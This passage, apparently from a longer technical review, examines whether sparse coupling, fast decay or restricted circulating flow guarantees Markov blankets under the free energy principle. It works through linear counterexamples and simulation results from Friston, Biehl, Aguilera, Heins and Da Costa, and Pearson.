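Under the definition, a partition also counts as dissipative when only one of the three groups decays quickly. The proof does not cover this case, since κ applies to all three groups. If the influences stay fixed, one fast group is enough to make the leak in the running example vanish. With decay rates of 1 for η and b and 10 for μ, the partial correlation is 0.023. If the influences grow along with the decay rate, the outcome depends on which group is fast.

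Suppose first that the internal state is fast and responds strongly to the blanket:

dμ/dt = −kμ + kb + noise

The equations for η and b are the original ones, with κ = 1. As k grows, μ follows the present value of b more closely and depends less on b's earlier values, so μ adds little information about η beyond what b already provides.

Now suppose instead that the blanket is fast and drives both sides strongly, while η and μ decay at a rate of 1:

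db/dt = −kb + noise

dη/dt = −η + kb + noise

dμ/dt = −μ + kb + noise

In this system, b kicks η and μ simultaneously and in rapid succession. Both accumulate the kicks, but b soon retains no trace of each one, so its present value contains very little information about the kicks that η and μ have both received.

| | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast internal state** | | | |
| Partial correlation of η and μ given b | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
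| Correlation of μ and b | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| **Fast blanket** | | | |
| Partial correlation of η and μ given b | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Correlation of μ and b | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.07 |

The fast internal state is the most favorable case for the lemma, because the leak goes to zero while the internal state stays closely tied to the blanket. Conditional independence then no longer means there is nothing to infer. But the partial correlation shrinks slowly. It first rises slightly, to 0.23 at k = 2, then falls roughly as the inverse of the square root of k, reaching 0.01 only when k is about 4,000. One reason is that fast decay also reduces the random scatter in μ, which makes the remaining dependence larger relative to that scatter.

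The fast blanket is a counterexample to the lemma as Friston and his co-authors word it. Inside and outside have no direct influence on each other, and one group has a large negative diagonal entry, so the partition meets their definition. But the partial correlation rises towards 1/2 as decay gets faster. The definition would rule this system out only if it also required influences to stay small relative to decay.

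Knowing that some of an organism's states settle quickly would therefore not be enough to show that it has a blanket. A sensor that settles quickly while the interior slowly adds up its signals is a poor blanket in this sense, even if the outside affects the interior only through the sensor. A slowly changing boundary is a much better blanket when the interior reacts to it almost at once.

### The simulation

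*Parcels and particles* offers a numerical demonstration for systems with more than three variables. Friston and his co-authors divided 24 states equally into external, blanket and internal groups and generated 512 random Jacobians. They drew the entries from a Gaussian with a variance of 1, left out the influences between internal and external states, and then added decay rates of 4 to the external and blanket states and 32 to the internal states. They plotted the variance of each entry of Q, J and H across the samples as a shade. The internal-external blocks of all three matrices are black, which they take as confirmation that the two groups are conditionally independent and that no probability circulates between them.

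In the simulation, an external state receives influences from 15 other states, seven external and eight in the blanket. Each influence has a typical size of 1, so their combined size is about √15, or 3.9. Because this almost equals the decay rate of 4, the external and blanket states are strongly coupled. An internal state receives influences of the same combined size but decays at a rate of 32, so only the internal states are weakly coupled to everything else.

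Some of the samples may not have had a steady state. The eigenvalues of a random 16 × 16 matrix with entries of this size typically extend to about √16 = 4, so a decay rate of 4 leaves the 16 external and blanket states close to the point where disturbances grow instead of dying out. The caption does not include how the simulation handled unstable samples.

The three-variable system shows roughly how little dependence to expect with such settings. With decay rates of 4, 4 and 32 and the influences of b set to 1, the partial correlation between η and μ is 0.002. The correlation with b is 0.12 for η, the external variable, and 0.08 for μ, the internal one. A partial correlation of 0.002 would look black in most shaded pictures, but it is not zero. Friston and his co-authors do not quantify the dependence that remained in their own simulation or vary the decay rates to see how it changes.

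### Three meanings of "dissipative"

"Dissipation" can mean fast decay as well as gradient flow or heat production, and the three have different consequences for a blanket.

| "Dissipative" means | Does a missing influence give conditional independence? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| All the flow is gradient flow, with no circulation | Yes, exactly, if the noise is independent | The symmetric system has a partial correlation of 0 |
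| Decay is fast relative to all influences | Approximately | The running example at κ = 10 has a partial correlation of 0.0025 |
| The system produces a lot of entropy | Not in general | The running example with J multiplied by 10 produces ten times as much entropy and still has a partial correlation of 0.2 |

Raising κ in the running example makes the system more dissipative in the lemma's sense but less dissipative in the sense of entropy production, which falls from 1 at κ = 1 to 0.1 at κ = 10. The heat that living things give off therefore does not support the lemma. In the small spin networks that Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues simulated, the dependence across the blanket rose with entropy production. But high entropy production does not rule out a blanket. In the four-variable ring with one-way influences, probability circulates continually and the blanket is exact.

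*Parcels and particles* switches between these meanings without saying so. In the proof, "dissipative" describes the gradient flow in one line and the limit of large κ in another. Elsewhere the paper compares solenoidal flow to a frictionless pendulum, which neither uses nor creates energy. This could mislead a reader who is thinking of heat, because heat in a steady state comes from the solenoidal circulation.

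### Does the condition hold in the brain data?

Friston and his co-authors applied their method to brain scans of one person watching moving patterns. They estimated a Jacobian from the recordings and grouped the states into parcels. To reach each coarser scale, they discarded each parcel's internal states and kept the slowest patterns of activity in its blanket as the new states. They repeated this until a single parcel remained, at the fourth scale.

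At every step, this procedure discards the patterns that decay fastest, so the remaining states are slower. The paper presents this slowing as one of its main findings. Unless the influences between parcels weaken at least as much, each step takes the system further from the lemma's condition for approximately valid blankets. At the third scale, where several parcels still remained, the published article reports a pattern in the visual cortex whose estimated decay rate has the wrong sign, so in the linear model it would grow instead of dying away. The lemma does not apply to such a linear system, because it never reaches a steady state.

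Long delays are another reason for caution, because they make the present state of a blanket a poor record of its past. The correlation between the two most strongly coupled patterns at the third scale was almost zero at any one moment but peaked at a lag of about eight seconds. Effects of a visual stimulus lasted for a minute or more. These results do not prove that the parcels lacked blankets, since the study did not test conditional independence directly, but fast decay is not a plausible reason for assuming that they had them.

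The main text of the published article does not contain the lemma and refers readers elsewhere for the formal definition of a blanket. Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues cite the asymptotic result from the article's supplementary material. The main text still equates conditional independence with a zero in the Jacobian. For a fuller discussion, it refers readers to *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, in which Friston, Da Costa and Parr put conditions on the circulating flow instead of relying on fast decay.

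## The claim that sparse coupling is enough if circulating flow is restricted

Fast decay makes a blanket approximately valid at best, but the main defence of the free energy principle aims at an exact blanket. Circulation allows variables to be statistically dependent even when a direct influence between them is missing, so ruling out the harmful circulation should make sparse coupling (the absence of some direct influences) enough. Friston, Da Costa and Parr made this argument in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, their reply to the counterexamples of Biehl and colleagues. Their restriction produces exact blankets, even in systems far from equilibrium, but it is harder to say why a real system should satisfy it.

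### The restricted form of the flow

Friston, Da Costa and Parr sort the variables into two halves. Active and internal states are "autonomous", because external states do not influence them directly. External and sensory states make up the other half. Probability may circulate within each half but not between them, so Q_ηa, Q_ημ, Q_sa and Q_sμ are all zero. Later papers call this the "canonical" or "normal" form of the flow. With independent noise and one variable in each group, it allows the following:

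| Pair | Circulation | Dependence given the other variables | Direct influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| External and sensory | yes | yes | in either direction |
| Active and internal | yes | yes | in either direction |
| Sensory and active | no | yes | mutual, in a fixed ratio |
| External and active | no | no | only of active on external |
| Sensory and internal | no | no | only of sensory on internal |
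| External and internal | no | no | none |

The permitted circulation includes many familiar rhythms. Friston, Da Costa and Parr mention the eardrum, which oscillates with the air outside, and the pacemakers and pattern generators in the nervous system that drive breathing and vocalisation. Also forbidding circulation between external and sensory states, and between active and internal states, gives the special case that Friston assumed in 2013.

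Two equations are enough to show that the restricted form produces a blanket. Friston's partition says that internal states influence neither external nor sensory states. With constant Q and no circulation between the halves, J = (Q − Γ)H turns these two missing influences into

0 = −Γ_η H_ημ + Q_ηs H_sμ

0 = −Q_ηs H_ημ − Γ_s H_sμ.

Solving the second equation for H_sμ and substituting it into the first gives

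(Γ_η Γ_s + Q_ηs²) H_ημ = 0.

The bracket is always positive, so H_ημ must be zero, and then H_sμ is zero too. This holds however strong the circulation between η and s is. The argument also works for groups of variables, because noise in every variable makes the relevant block of Q − Γ invertible.

This is a much better result than the lemma about fast decay. It gives an exact blanket at any coupling strength, and it allows the one-way influences that equilibrium rules out. For example, let all the noise strengths be 1 and let

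dη/dt = −η + ½a + noise

ds/dt = −5s + 3η + a + noise

da/dt = −5a + 3μ + s + noise

dμ/dt = −μ + ½s + noise

The outside drives the sensor, the sensor drives the interior, the interior drives the active variable, and the active variable acts on the outside. None of these four influences has one in return. The circulation is Q_ηs = −½ and Q_aμ = ½, and H is

| | η | s | a | μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
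| η | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| s | −2 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| a | 0 | −1 | 4 | −2 |
| μ | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

The correlation between η and μ is 0.29, and it falls to zero when we condition on s and a. So an exact blanket is compatible with a complete loop of perception and action.

The restricted form requires s and a to influence each other. Its two halves depend on each other only through H_sa, since the influence of a on η is Q_ηs H_sa and the influence of s on μ is −Q_aμ H_sa. If s and a did not act on each other, H_sa would be zero and the organism would be cut off from its surroundings. If one deletes only the influence of a on s and keeps every other number in the example, the system still has Friston's partition, but the partial correlation between η and μ given the blanket is now 0.017, which is small but means the blanket is no longer exact.

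### Zeros in J do not produce zeros in H

Friston, Da Costa and Parr give a different argument in their main text, and one step in it is wrong. They take sparse coupling to mean that no state is influenced by all the others, so each row of J contains at least one zero. They then infer, by inspecting J = (Q − Γ)H, that each row of H must also contain a zero. This mistaken inference appears in both the 2020 preprint and the published 2021 article.

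The three-variable system, in which b drives both η and μ, is a counterexample to the claim that sparse coupling alone is enough. Neither η nor μ influences any other variable, so every row of J has a zero, but H has none. The system is outside the restricted form because Q_ηb and Q_μb are both ½, so circulation crosses from one half to the other whether b is counted as sensory (between b and μ) or active (between η and b).

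After this step, Friston, Da Costa and Parr assume the conditional independencies they want and set the crossing entries of Q to zero, which makes the forbidden influences vanish from J. This argues from the blanket to the dynamics. The two equations above give the converse, so the result for the restricted form still holds despite the mistake. But the mistake removes the reason for thinking that sparse coupling leads to the restricted form.

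They also describe crossing circulation as "precluded" when a blanket emerges under sparse coupling. This is too strong, because the restricted form of the flow is sufficient for a blanket but not necessary. In the ring of four variables with one-way influences, the partition holds and the blanket is exact, yet probability circulates between sensory and internal states and between active and external ones. The article lists circular influence as another structure one could consider. The additional independencies in the table do not force the crossing entries to be zero either. In the four-variable example just given, one can set Q_ηa, Q_ημ, Q_sa and Q_sμ to any common value without changing H or creating a forbidden influence.

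### The sparse coupling conjecture

A bolder proposal would make the restriction unnecessary. Friston, Heins and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Chaos and Markov Blankets*, conjecture that in sufficiently high-dimensional and nonlinear systems, two variables are conditionally independent given all the rest if at least one of them does not influence the other. In symbols,

J_uv J_vu = 0 implies H_uv = 0.

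If this claim were true, a one-way influence would be as compatible with conditional independence as no influence at all. One could then read blankets directly off a diagram of what influences what, and organisms would have them as a matter of course.

The argument begins with the formula for J_uv. When v does not influence u, that formula becomes

0 = Q_uv H_vv − Γ_u H_uv + other terms.

Either every term is zero or some terms cancel. Friston, Heins and colleagues treat cancellation as an "edge case", because in a nonlinear system the terms would have to match at every point in state space. If we ignore this case, Γ_u H_uv must be zero on its own, and H_uv must be zero because Γ_u is positive.

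In the three-variable system, b influences η and η does not influence b, but H_ηb is −1/3. The influence of η on b is zero because three terms cancel: −Γ_b H_bη is 1/3, Q_bη H_ηη is −5/12, and the circulation between b and μ contributes 1/12. Friston, Heins and colleagues concede that such cases predominate in linear systems, which is why the conjecture mentions nonlinearity.

They had originally presented the conjecture as a result. The journal's published peer-review record for *Stochastic Chaos and Markov Blankets* shows how it changed. An anonymous reviewer tried the simplest one-way system available,

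dx/dt = −0.1x + noise

dy/dt = −y + x + noise,

and, with a colleague's help, worked out its steady state. With noise of variance 1 per unit time, the variances are 5 and 111/22 and the covariance is 50/11, so the correlation is about 0.9. There are no other variables to condition on. The supposed result required both Q_xy and H_xy to be zero, but Q_xy is 10/11 and H_xy is not zero either.

The reviewer also objected that having every term vanish is just as special as having them cancel, and that cancellation is the normal case. Counting parameters supports this. A linear two-variable system in which y does not influence x has three adjustable parameters: two decay rates and the influence of x on y. If every term vanishes, so does the influence of x on y, leaving only the decay rates.

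Friston, Heins and colleagues offered the intuition that you can't tell where something is from how it is moving. The reviewer replied that recent motion is informative about position. If x was high a moment ago, it is probably still high, and y has been rising since then. In the next version, Friston, Heins and colleagues replaced the claimed result with a conjecture. The reviewer accepted this but noted that adding nonlinear terms to the example did not seem to help.

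If one variable influences another but not the reverse, and both have unbounded scales, the two are always dependent in the steady state, whether or not the equations are linear. If x influenced y and the two were independent, the flow of y would have to offset the spreading of the same distribution of y at each value of x. The flow would then be the same at every x, which contradicts the assumption that x influences y.

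Adding variables can change this, as in the four-variable loop, where a acts on η and H_ηa is zero. But it does not guarantee independence. If x influences y, then x is an ancestor of both, so by the theorem of Boege and colleagues the pattern of influences never ensures that x and y are independent given the rest, however many other variables there are. For any pattern without the required separation, they construct a linear system with equal noise in which the two variables are dependent. The conjecture can therefore be true only of some restricted class of systems, or of most systems in a sense its proponents have yet to define. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) states it for all "sufficiently large, sparsely coupled" systems, and so relies on size to produce the independence.

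### The conditions of Heins and Da Costa

Heins and Da Costa asked what has to be true of Q for the implication to hold. For a linear system in which μ does not influence η, their formula for H_ημ gives an exact answer: the terms Q_ηi H_iμ must add up to zero. In the restricted form, only the sensory contribution to the sum remains, and the condition shrinks to

Q_ηs H_sμ = 0.

The equivalent condition from the other side of the blanket is H_ηa Q_aμ = 0. If there is no circulation between any of the groups, both conditions hold. Heins and Da Costa single out this case as one in which sparse coupling guarantees a blanket.

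Otherwise they treat it as an open question how often linear systems meet the condition. They suggest that Q and H are sparse in large systems with local interactions, which would make such products likely to vanish. But their calculation uses only the restriction that μ does not influence η. Friston's partition also forbids μ from influencing s, and the two equations at the start of this section show that with both restrictions, H_sμ is zero whatever the value of Q_ηs. Within the restricted form, the condition is therefore always met, whatever the system's size, which makes the defence stronger than they claimed.

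Heins and Da Costa also confirm the restricted form of the sparse coupling conjecture for linear systems. Given a blanket between η and μ, if η does not influence a, then H_ηa is zero, even though a influences η. The conjecture needs a restricted class of this kind.

In nonlinear systems, Q can vary from place to place, and J then contains extra terms. To remove them, Heins and Da Costa propose a locality condition, under which the circulation between two variables may depend only on those two variables. For example, the speed at which an eardrum and the surrounding air circulate could depend on the positions of both, but not on the state of the brain. Without locality, μ could influence s even if the two were conditionally independent, as in the earlier example where μ sets the speed of rotation between η and b.

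For the blanket itself, a weaker condition is enough, namely that the circulation among external and sensory states does not depend on internal states. The extra terms then vanish from both of the influences that the partition forbids, so the two equations hold at every point, with the local value of Q_ηs, and H_ημ is zero everywhere. This does not require a Gaussian distribution. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) use conditions of this weaker kind in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, along with the ban on circulation between the halves.

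### A finding or an assumption?

In the same 2022 paper, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues also redefine "sparse coupling" as a solution in which every term in the formula for J_uv is zero. As they note, this implicitly rules out cases in which non-zero terms cancel. One term in the formula is Γ_u H_uv, so the definition itself requires conditional independence. By this definition, the three-variable system is not sparsely coupled, although two of its variables influence nothing.

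The term can be defined this way, but the definition cannot then support a claim about diagrams of influence. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues then write that any such diagram with absent or one-way influences "admits a Markov blanket". If "admits" means that some system with that pattern has a blanket, the four-variable loop is a good example. But the three-variable system is a counterexample if "admits" means that a system has a blanket because it has the pattern.

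The restriction on Q has a similar status. Q is not an extra physical ingredient that an experimenter could adjust while leaving the equations of motion alone. In a linear system, J and Γ determine Q completely. To forbid certain entries of Q is therefore to require exact relations among the strengths of the influences. With one variable in each group and fixed noise, Friston's partition leaves twelve entries of J free, whereas the restricted form has nine adjustable numbers, seven in H and two in Q. The difference amounts to three equations:

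- The influences of s on a and of a on s must be in the same ratio as the noise strengths of the variables they act on.
- The strength with which a acts on η must equal Q_ηs H_sa, and the other influences already fix both factors.
- The strength with which s acts on μ must equal −Q_aμ H_sa, which the other influences also fix.

In the four-variable loop, the restriction holds only if the influence of a on η is exactly ½. If an organism pushed twice as hard on its surroundings and nothing else changed, the restriction would no longer hold. The organism might still have a blanket, but the restriction would not be the reason.

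The restriction also doesn't make a blanket easier to detect. To check the restriction in a linear system, one normally solves the Lyapunov equation for the steady state and computes Q from that. But the steady state already gives H, which is enough to tell directly whether there is a blanket. The restriction would be a useful test only if we knew from something else about the physics that circulation does not cross between the halves.

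Friston, Da Costa and Parr agree with Biehl and colleagues that missing influences do not generally imply a blanket, and reply that the free energy principle applies only where both the missing influences and the blanket are present. They describe their contribution as specifying sufficient conditions for a blanket. On that reading, the restriction limits the scope of the principle, and calling it a failed derivation would be unfair. But it also means we cannot assume that a cell or a brain falls within that scope just because its interior and surroundings interact only through a boundary.

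The restriction does a second job in the theory, which may explain its appeal. It allows the motion of the autonomous states to be written as

f_α = (Q_αα − Γ_α)∇_α ℑ,

where α stands for active and internal states together. Their motion then depends only on how surprisal changes with their own values, as the inferential interpretation requires. Aguilera and colleagues point out that the original derivation went further and removed circulation between all four groups. They found it unclear how the more permissive form connects to the minimisation of free energy. A defender who relaxes the restriction to admit more organisms therefore has more to prove later on.

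### The appeal to short-range interactions

Defenders of the claim argue that real systems should meet this restriction because most physical interactions are short-range. Friston, Da Costa and Parr suggest that the case without any circulation between groups may be ubiquitous in systems with short-range interactions, with a simple cell as the model. Heins and Da Costa argue that where only neighbours interact, as among cells or animals in a group, circulation should also be local and depend only on the neighbours involved. They present this as an expectation that future work should check in realistic models.

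The claim has some merit, because in a large body the far interior and the far exterior may influence each other so little that any circulation between them is negligible. But short-range influence does not make circulation strictly short-range. Consider a one-way chain of four variables, each driving the next, with all decay rates, influences and noise strengths equal to 1. Only neighbours interact, yet the circulation between the first variable and the second, third and fourth is 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 in size, which shrinks with distance but does not reach zero.

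Locality also does not rule out the most damaging circulation, which lies at the boundary. The restricted form forbids circulation between sensory and active states, which are next to each other in a cell. In the chain, if the variables are external, sensory, active and internal in that order, the circulation between sensory and active has size 5/8, the largest of the four that the restricted form forbids. The simpler three-variable system also has no blanket, even though its interactions and circulation are both confined to neighbours.

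Friston, Da Costa and Parr's example, a thermometer, is a chain of this sort. The external state is the ambient temperature, the sensory state is the temperature of the mercury in the bulb, the active state is the mercury's volume, and the internal state is the height of the column. They reason that once the volume is known, the ambient temperature gives no further information about the height. That is right if the height follows the volume instantly. But if each quantity lags behind the one before it and has its own noise, as in the chain above, the partial correlation between ambient temperature and height given the other two is −0.013. This is too small to matter much for a thermometer, but it is not zero, even though the interactions are short-range.

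*Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?* (Pearson, 2026) tested the idea in a system with no long-range interactions. The Gray–Scott model describes two chemicals that react and diffuse across a surface. Under suitable conditions, they form spots that grow, divide, compete for material and die. Pearson measured the average concentration inside each spot and in a ring just outside it, across tens of thousands of observations, and estimated the conditional mutual information between the two. It measures the dependence left between two variables once a third is known, and is zero exactly when they are conditionally independent.

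The interior and the ring shared 0.075 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Conditioning on the concentrations at the spot's edge lowered this only to 0.061, and conditioning on the flow of chemicals across the edge raised it to 0.130. Pearson attributes the increase to the flow being a common effect of the concentrations on both sides, like an alarm that either a burglary or an earthquake can set off.

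A thicker boundary did much better. Pearson conditioned on the flow together with a summary of a band around the spot, and measured how much the interior still revealed about the region beyond the band. A spot has a radius of about 21 pixels. For comparison, Pearson repeated the test on disks of the same size in places with no spot:

| Dependence left (nats) | No band | 8-pixel band | 16-pixel band | 24-pixel band |
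|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spots | 0.173 | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.000 |
| Disks without a spot | 0.217 | 0.018 | −0.008 | −0.006 |

The small negative values are estimation noise. Short-range interactions produced a very good blanket here, once it was about as thick as the spot's radius. This supports the outcome the defenders expected but not their explanation, since Pearson did not measure Q. The simulation also has no noise, whereas the theory assumes some. Averages over a region could also miss dependences in the finer detail.

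The empty disks also had blankets, and needed a thinner band than the spots did. This makes it harder to argue that a blanket marks out a living thing. In a medium where everything interacts only with its neighbours, a thick enough layer will separate almost any region from the rest, whether or not anything is inside it.

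## The claim that blankets are rare away from equilibrium

Writers on the free energy principle usually work with four groups of variables, without the thick layer of matter that may screen off almost anything. Critics argue that, away from equilibrium, such systems hardly ever have an exact blanket. The dispute began when Biehl and colleagues objected that Friston's *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics* had treated conditional independence as a consequence of the partition. They used two small linear systems to prove that neither property implies the other. Aguilera and colleagues then asked how special a system has to be to have both.

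### The two counterexamples

Both of Biehl and colleagues' systems have one variable in each group, with decay rates and noise strengths of 1. The first contains every influence that Friston's partition permits, each with a strength of −2/3:

dη/dt = −η − ⅔s − ⅔a + noise

ds/dt = −s − ⅔η − ⅔a + noise

da/dt = −a − ⅔s − ⅔μ + noise

dμ/dt = −μ − ⅔s − ⅔a + noise

Internal and external states do not act on each other directly, but H_ημ is −12/85. The correlation between η and μ is 0.44, and conditioning on both blanket variables lowers it only to 0.15. Probability circulates between external and active states and between sensory and internal states, with magnitude 3/8 in each case. Friston, Da Costa and Parr ruled out this crossing circulation in their reply.

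The second system has the opposite property, a perfect blanket even though its interior and exterior influence each other directly. The permitted influences are now −1/2, and Biehl and colleagues add all four forbidden ones, including those between η and μ. They set the strength of the forbidden influences to about −0.08, a root of a fifth-degree equation, which makes H_ημ exactly zero. A slightly different strength would destroy the blanket.

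These examples show that dissipative dynamics do not guarantee a Markov blanket, but they do not establish how rare blankets are, since nearly all other systems could still have one.

### Three kinds of loop

Aguilera and colleagues studied this question for linear systems with weak influences. In the expansion described earlier, every system with Friston's partition has a blanket to first order (ignoring products of two or more influences). But to first order, η and μ are uncorrelated even without conditioning on the blanket, so the blanket has nothing to screen off.

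A leak generally appears at second order, caused by blanket variables that act on both internal and external states. Friston's partition allows this, since sensory states may act on external states and active states may act on internal ones. But if an organism's sensors do not disturb its surroundings and its active states do not act on its interior, any leak has to appear at a higher order.

Aguilera and colleagues compare three arrangements. The "canonical" loop contains all the permitted influences. In the circular loop, influences run one way, as in the earlier four-variable ring, but may differ in strength. In the symmetric loop, the groups form a chain (external, sensory, active, internal) and neighbours influence each other equally. The circular and symmetric loops both keep the blanket at second order, but Aguilera and colleagues expect it to fail in general when the influences are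 stronger, unless the influences are perfectly symmetric.

| Loop | Influences between groups | Lowest order at which the blanket can fail | Partial correlation of η and μ given s and a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | all that the partition permits | second | 0.036 |
| Circular | four, all one-way | fourth | 0.0007 |
| Symmetric | only mutual ones, between neighbours | none, with one variable per group | 0 |

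The last column uses influences of strength 1/4, except in the circular loop, where a acts on η with strength 1/2. If all the strengths in the circular loop were equal, it would have an exact blanket, so perfect symmetry is not the only exception.

The circular loop has no third-order leak because every route round the ring from η to μ has an even number of steps. At fourth order, the covariance that remains between η and μ once s and a are known is

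(1/16)[J_ηa J_aμ (J_μs² − J_aμ²) + J_sη J_μs (J_ηa² − J_sη²)].

The bracket is zero when the four influences are equal, and small when they are weak. Halving all four divides the bracket by sixteen, but divides the leak in the canonical loop by only about four. Even in a strongly coupled ring, where three of the influences are 1/2 and the fourth, that of action on the outside, is 1, the partial correlation is only 0.008.

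In the symmetric loop with one variable per group and equal noise, the system is at equilibrium, so the blanket is exact at any strength that keeps the system stable. If a group contains several variables that circulate among themselves, the system is out of equilibrium and a leak can appear, again at fourth order.

The claim that blankets are rare does not hold equally for all three loops. Two of them have exact blankets only at special coupling strengths, but a plain one-way circuit of perception and action comes much closer to having one than the canonical loop does.

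### Why forbidding circulation forces a symmetric exchange

The version of the free energy principle that Aguilera and colleagues examine requires a Markov blanket. To connect the motion of each group of variables with free energy, it also requires that no probability circulate between the groups. Their strongest conclusion about living things follows from this second requirement.

At equilibrium, every influence comes with one in return. The same holds between groups whenever no probability circulates between them, even if it circulates inside them. The influence of group β on group α is then

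J_αβ = (Q_αα − Γ_α)H_αβ.

The matrix in brackets is invertible and H is symmetric, so J_αβ and J_βα can be zero only together.

Friston's partition therefore reduces to the same chain as at equilibrium, which is the arrangement of the symmetric loop. Biehl and colleagues reached the same chain by a similar argument. They doubt that its middle links should still be called "sensory" and "active", because the sensory variable no longer directly affects the interior and the active variable no longer directly affects the world.

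The chain is an odd model of an organism because every exchange between its groups is balanced, so it can leave equilibrium only through what happens inside each group. An organism can be affected by something it does not affect in return, as when starlight changes the state of a retina. Aguilera and colleagues object that living things depend on unbalanced exchange with their surroundings to take in and expel matter and energy, and to keep their interior different from what lies outside.

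The milder restriction of Friston, Da Costa and Parr forbids circulation only between the two halves of the system. Aguilera and colleagues say that it runs into similar problems. In general this is too strong, because the restriction is compatible with a complete loop of one-way influences, as the four-variable example in the previous section showed. For weakly coupled systems, though, they have a point. To first order, and with equal decay rates and noise,

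Q_ηa ≈ ½J_ηa,

so if Q_ηa has to be zero, the action of a on η must be as small as a second-order term. Suppose the sensory variable responds to the outside with strength 0.1 without acting back, and s and a influence each other with strength 0.1. The restriction then sets the action on the outside at about 0.005. A weakly coupled organism of this kind would sense its surroundings twenty times as strongly as it acted on them.

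None of the three loops meets every condition. The symmetric loop has a blanket and no circulation between groups, but it lacks one-way perception and action. The circular loop has one-way perception and action and nearly has a blanket, but circulation runs between its groups. When Aguilera and colleagues write that the principle's requirements hold only in "a very narrow space of parameters", they mean the blanket and the absence of circulation together. Their claim is stronger for both conditions together than for the blanket alone.

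### What a pattern of influences guarantees

The theorem of Boege and colleagues identifies every independence that a pattern of influences guarantees regardless of coupling strength, not only those that form blankets. It requires independent noise and a flow that brings the system back from extreme values and so gives it a unique steady state.

What Boege and colleagues call the trek graph has a line between any two variables that share an ancestor, counting each variable as its own ancestor. For sets of variables I, J and K, the pattern guarantees that I and J are independent given the values of K exactly when every path from I to J in this graph passes through some variable outside all three sets.

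This reverses the role that known variables play in Pearl's rule, where learning a variable can block a path. In the trek graph, only variables that are neither compared nor conditioned on can block one. One of Boege and colleagues' examples has the influences 1 → 2 → 3 ← 4. Variable 4 shares no ancestor with 1 or 2, so it is independent of both. It follows that 1 and 4 are also independent given 2, but they need not be independent given 3, which both influence. Every conditional independence on the guaranteed list follows from unconditional ones, so conditioning is never guaranteed to make dependent variables independent.

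The guarantee is hard to meet for a Markov blanket, because internal, external and blanket states make up the whole system, so no other variable is left to block a path. The guarantee then requires that no path of lines connect internal and external states. Since any direct influence also produces a line, the system must consist of two parts that do not interact, one containing the internal states and the other the external states. Internal and external states with no common ancestor can still be dependent given the blanket. For example, if η and μ both drive b and nothing drives either of them, conditioning on b makes them dependent.

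So for systems whose parts interact, the pattern of influences never guarantees a blanket. Deleting more arrows from Friston's partition doesn't guarantee one either, unless the deletions cut the organism off from its environment altogether. But the theorem shows only that some systems with each such pattern lack a blanket, not how many do.

### Whether linear systems are a fair test

The article by Aguilera and colleagues drew several published replies, including Friston's *Very particular* (2022). One possible objection is that linear systems are poor models of life because they settle into a Gaussian distribution around a single resting point, whereas cells and brains can switch between states, oscillate and behave chaotically. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) accept the article's results but deny that they undermine the free energy principle.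 In their view, the article was only meant to test how well the principle applies to linear systems. Most of their reply concerns the interpretation of average flows as inference, and it does not change the results about blankets.

Aguilera and colleagues anticipated the objection. They expect blankets to be even rarer in nonlinear systems, because stronger influences create more complicated dependences in linear systems and nonlinearity should have a similar effect. This is a conjecture that doesn't follow from their calculations. There are better reasons to think that nonlinearity doesn't solve the problem.

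One comes from a small change to the three-variable system in which b drives both η and μ. Let the influence of b be any function g(b):

dη/dt = −η + g(b) + noise

dμ/dt = −μ + g(b) + noise

Suppose b is noisy and evolves in any way that does not depend on η or μ. Then η and μ are each the sum of private noise and a common part, M, which is a weighted average of past values of g(b). Given the present value of b, the covariance between η and μ equals the variance of M. A noisy variable's present value does not determine its past, so this variance is positive unless g is constant, and there is no exact blanket even when g is nonlinear.

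Linear results also carry over to nonlinear systems that stay near a stable resting point under weak noise. Such a system behaves almost like its linear approximation, so if conditional independence fails in the approximation, it fails in the system too. This applies to many models of homeostasis, in which an organism corrects small departures from a set temperature or concentration. The motion of a heartbeat or a chaotic system ranges too widely for one linear approximation to describe it, so the result does not extend to them.

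Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues tested a pair of coupled Lorenz systems (a standard model of chaos) and a network of spins, and found that sparse connections did not guarantee a Markov blanket in either.

An exact blanket is also less likely to arise by chance in a nonlinear system, because H_ημ has to be zero at every point. Defenders of the sparse coupling conjecture used the same reasoning to dismiss cancellations as edge cases, but some blankets found away from equilibrium, such as the one in the circular loop, depend on cancellation.

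The objection succeeds against a stronger reading of the critique, that no interesting class of nonlinear systems has blankets. Results on weakly coupled linear systems cannot show this, and the restricted flows of the previous section include nonlinear systems that have them. *From the free energy principle to a confederation of Bayesian mechanics*, the critics' response to the comments, describes their target as one of several technical theories within a broader programme.

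### Rare among which systems?

Heins and Da Costa raise a different difficulty. Blankets can only be called rare relative to some collection of systems, so the claim depends on how the Jacobians of those systems are assumed to be distributed. Aguilera and colleagues did not specify a distribution.

The logical point is correct, but it matters less for exact blankets. In a linear system with any fixed pattern of influences that connects inside and outside, even indirectly, H_ημ is a ratio of two polynomials in the entries of J. Such a function is either zero for every choice of entries or zero only on a set with no volume, as a curve has no area. The theorem of Boege and colleagues excludes the first possibility because it supplies a system with that pattern and no blanket. The probability of an exact blanket is therefore zero if the influence strengths and decay rates are drawn from any distribution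 with a smooth density, however large or sparse the pattern is.

This also bears on Heins and Da Costa's argument about large systems. They argue that the products Q_ηi H_iμ, whose sum determines the leak, should vanish because Q and H are mostly zeros. With 1,000 variables and five non-zero entries placed at random in the relevant row of each matrix, the chance of no overlap is about 97.5%.

The calculation is right, but both of its assumptions are doubtful. Sparse equations of motion do not generally make Q and H sparse. Assuming that H is mostly zeros amounts to assuming that most pairs of variables are already conditionally independent, which is close to the conclusion. The non-zero entries are also not placed at random. For a variable just outside a membrane and one just inside it, both rows are likely to have large entries at the membrane, as happens at b in the three-variable system.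 The argument works best for pairs far from the boundary on either side, where there is little dependence to screen off.

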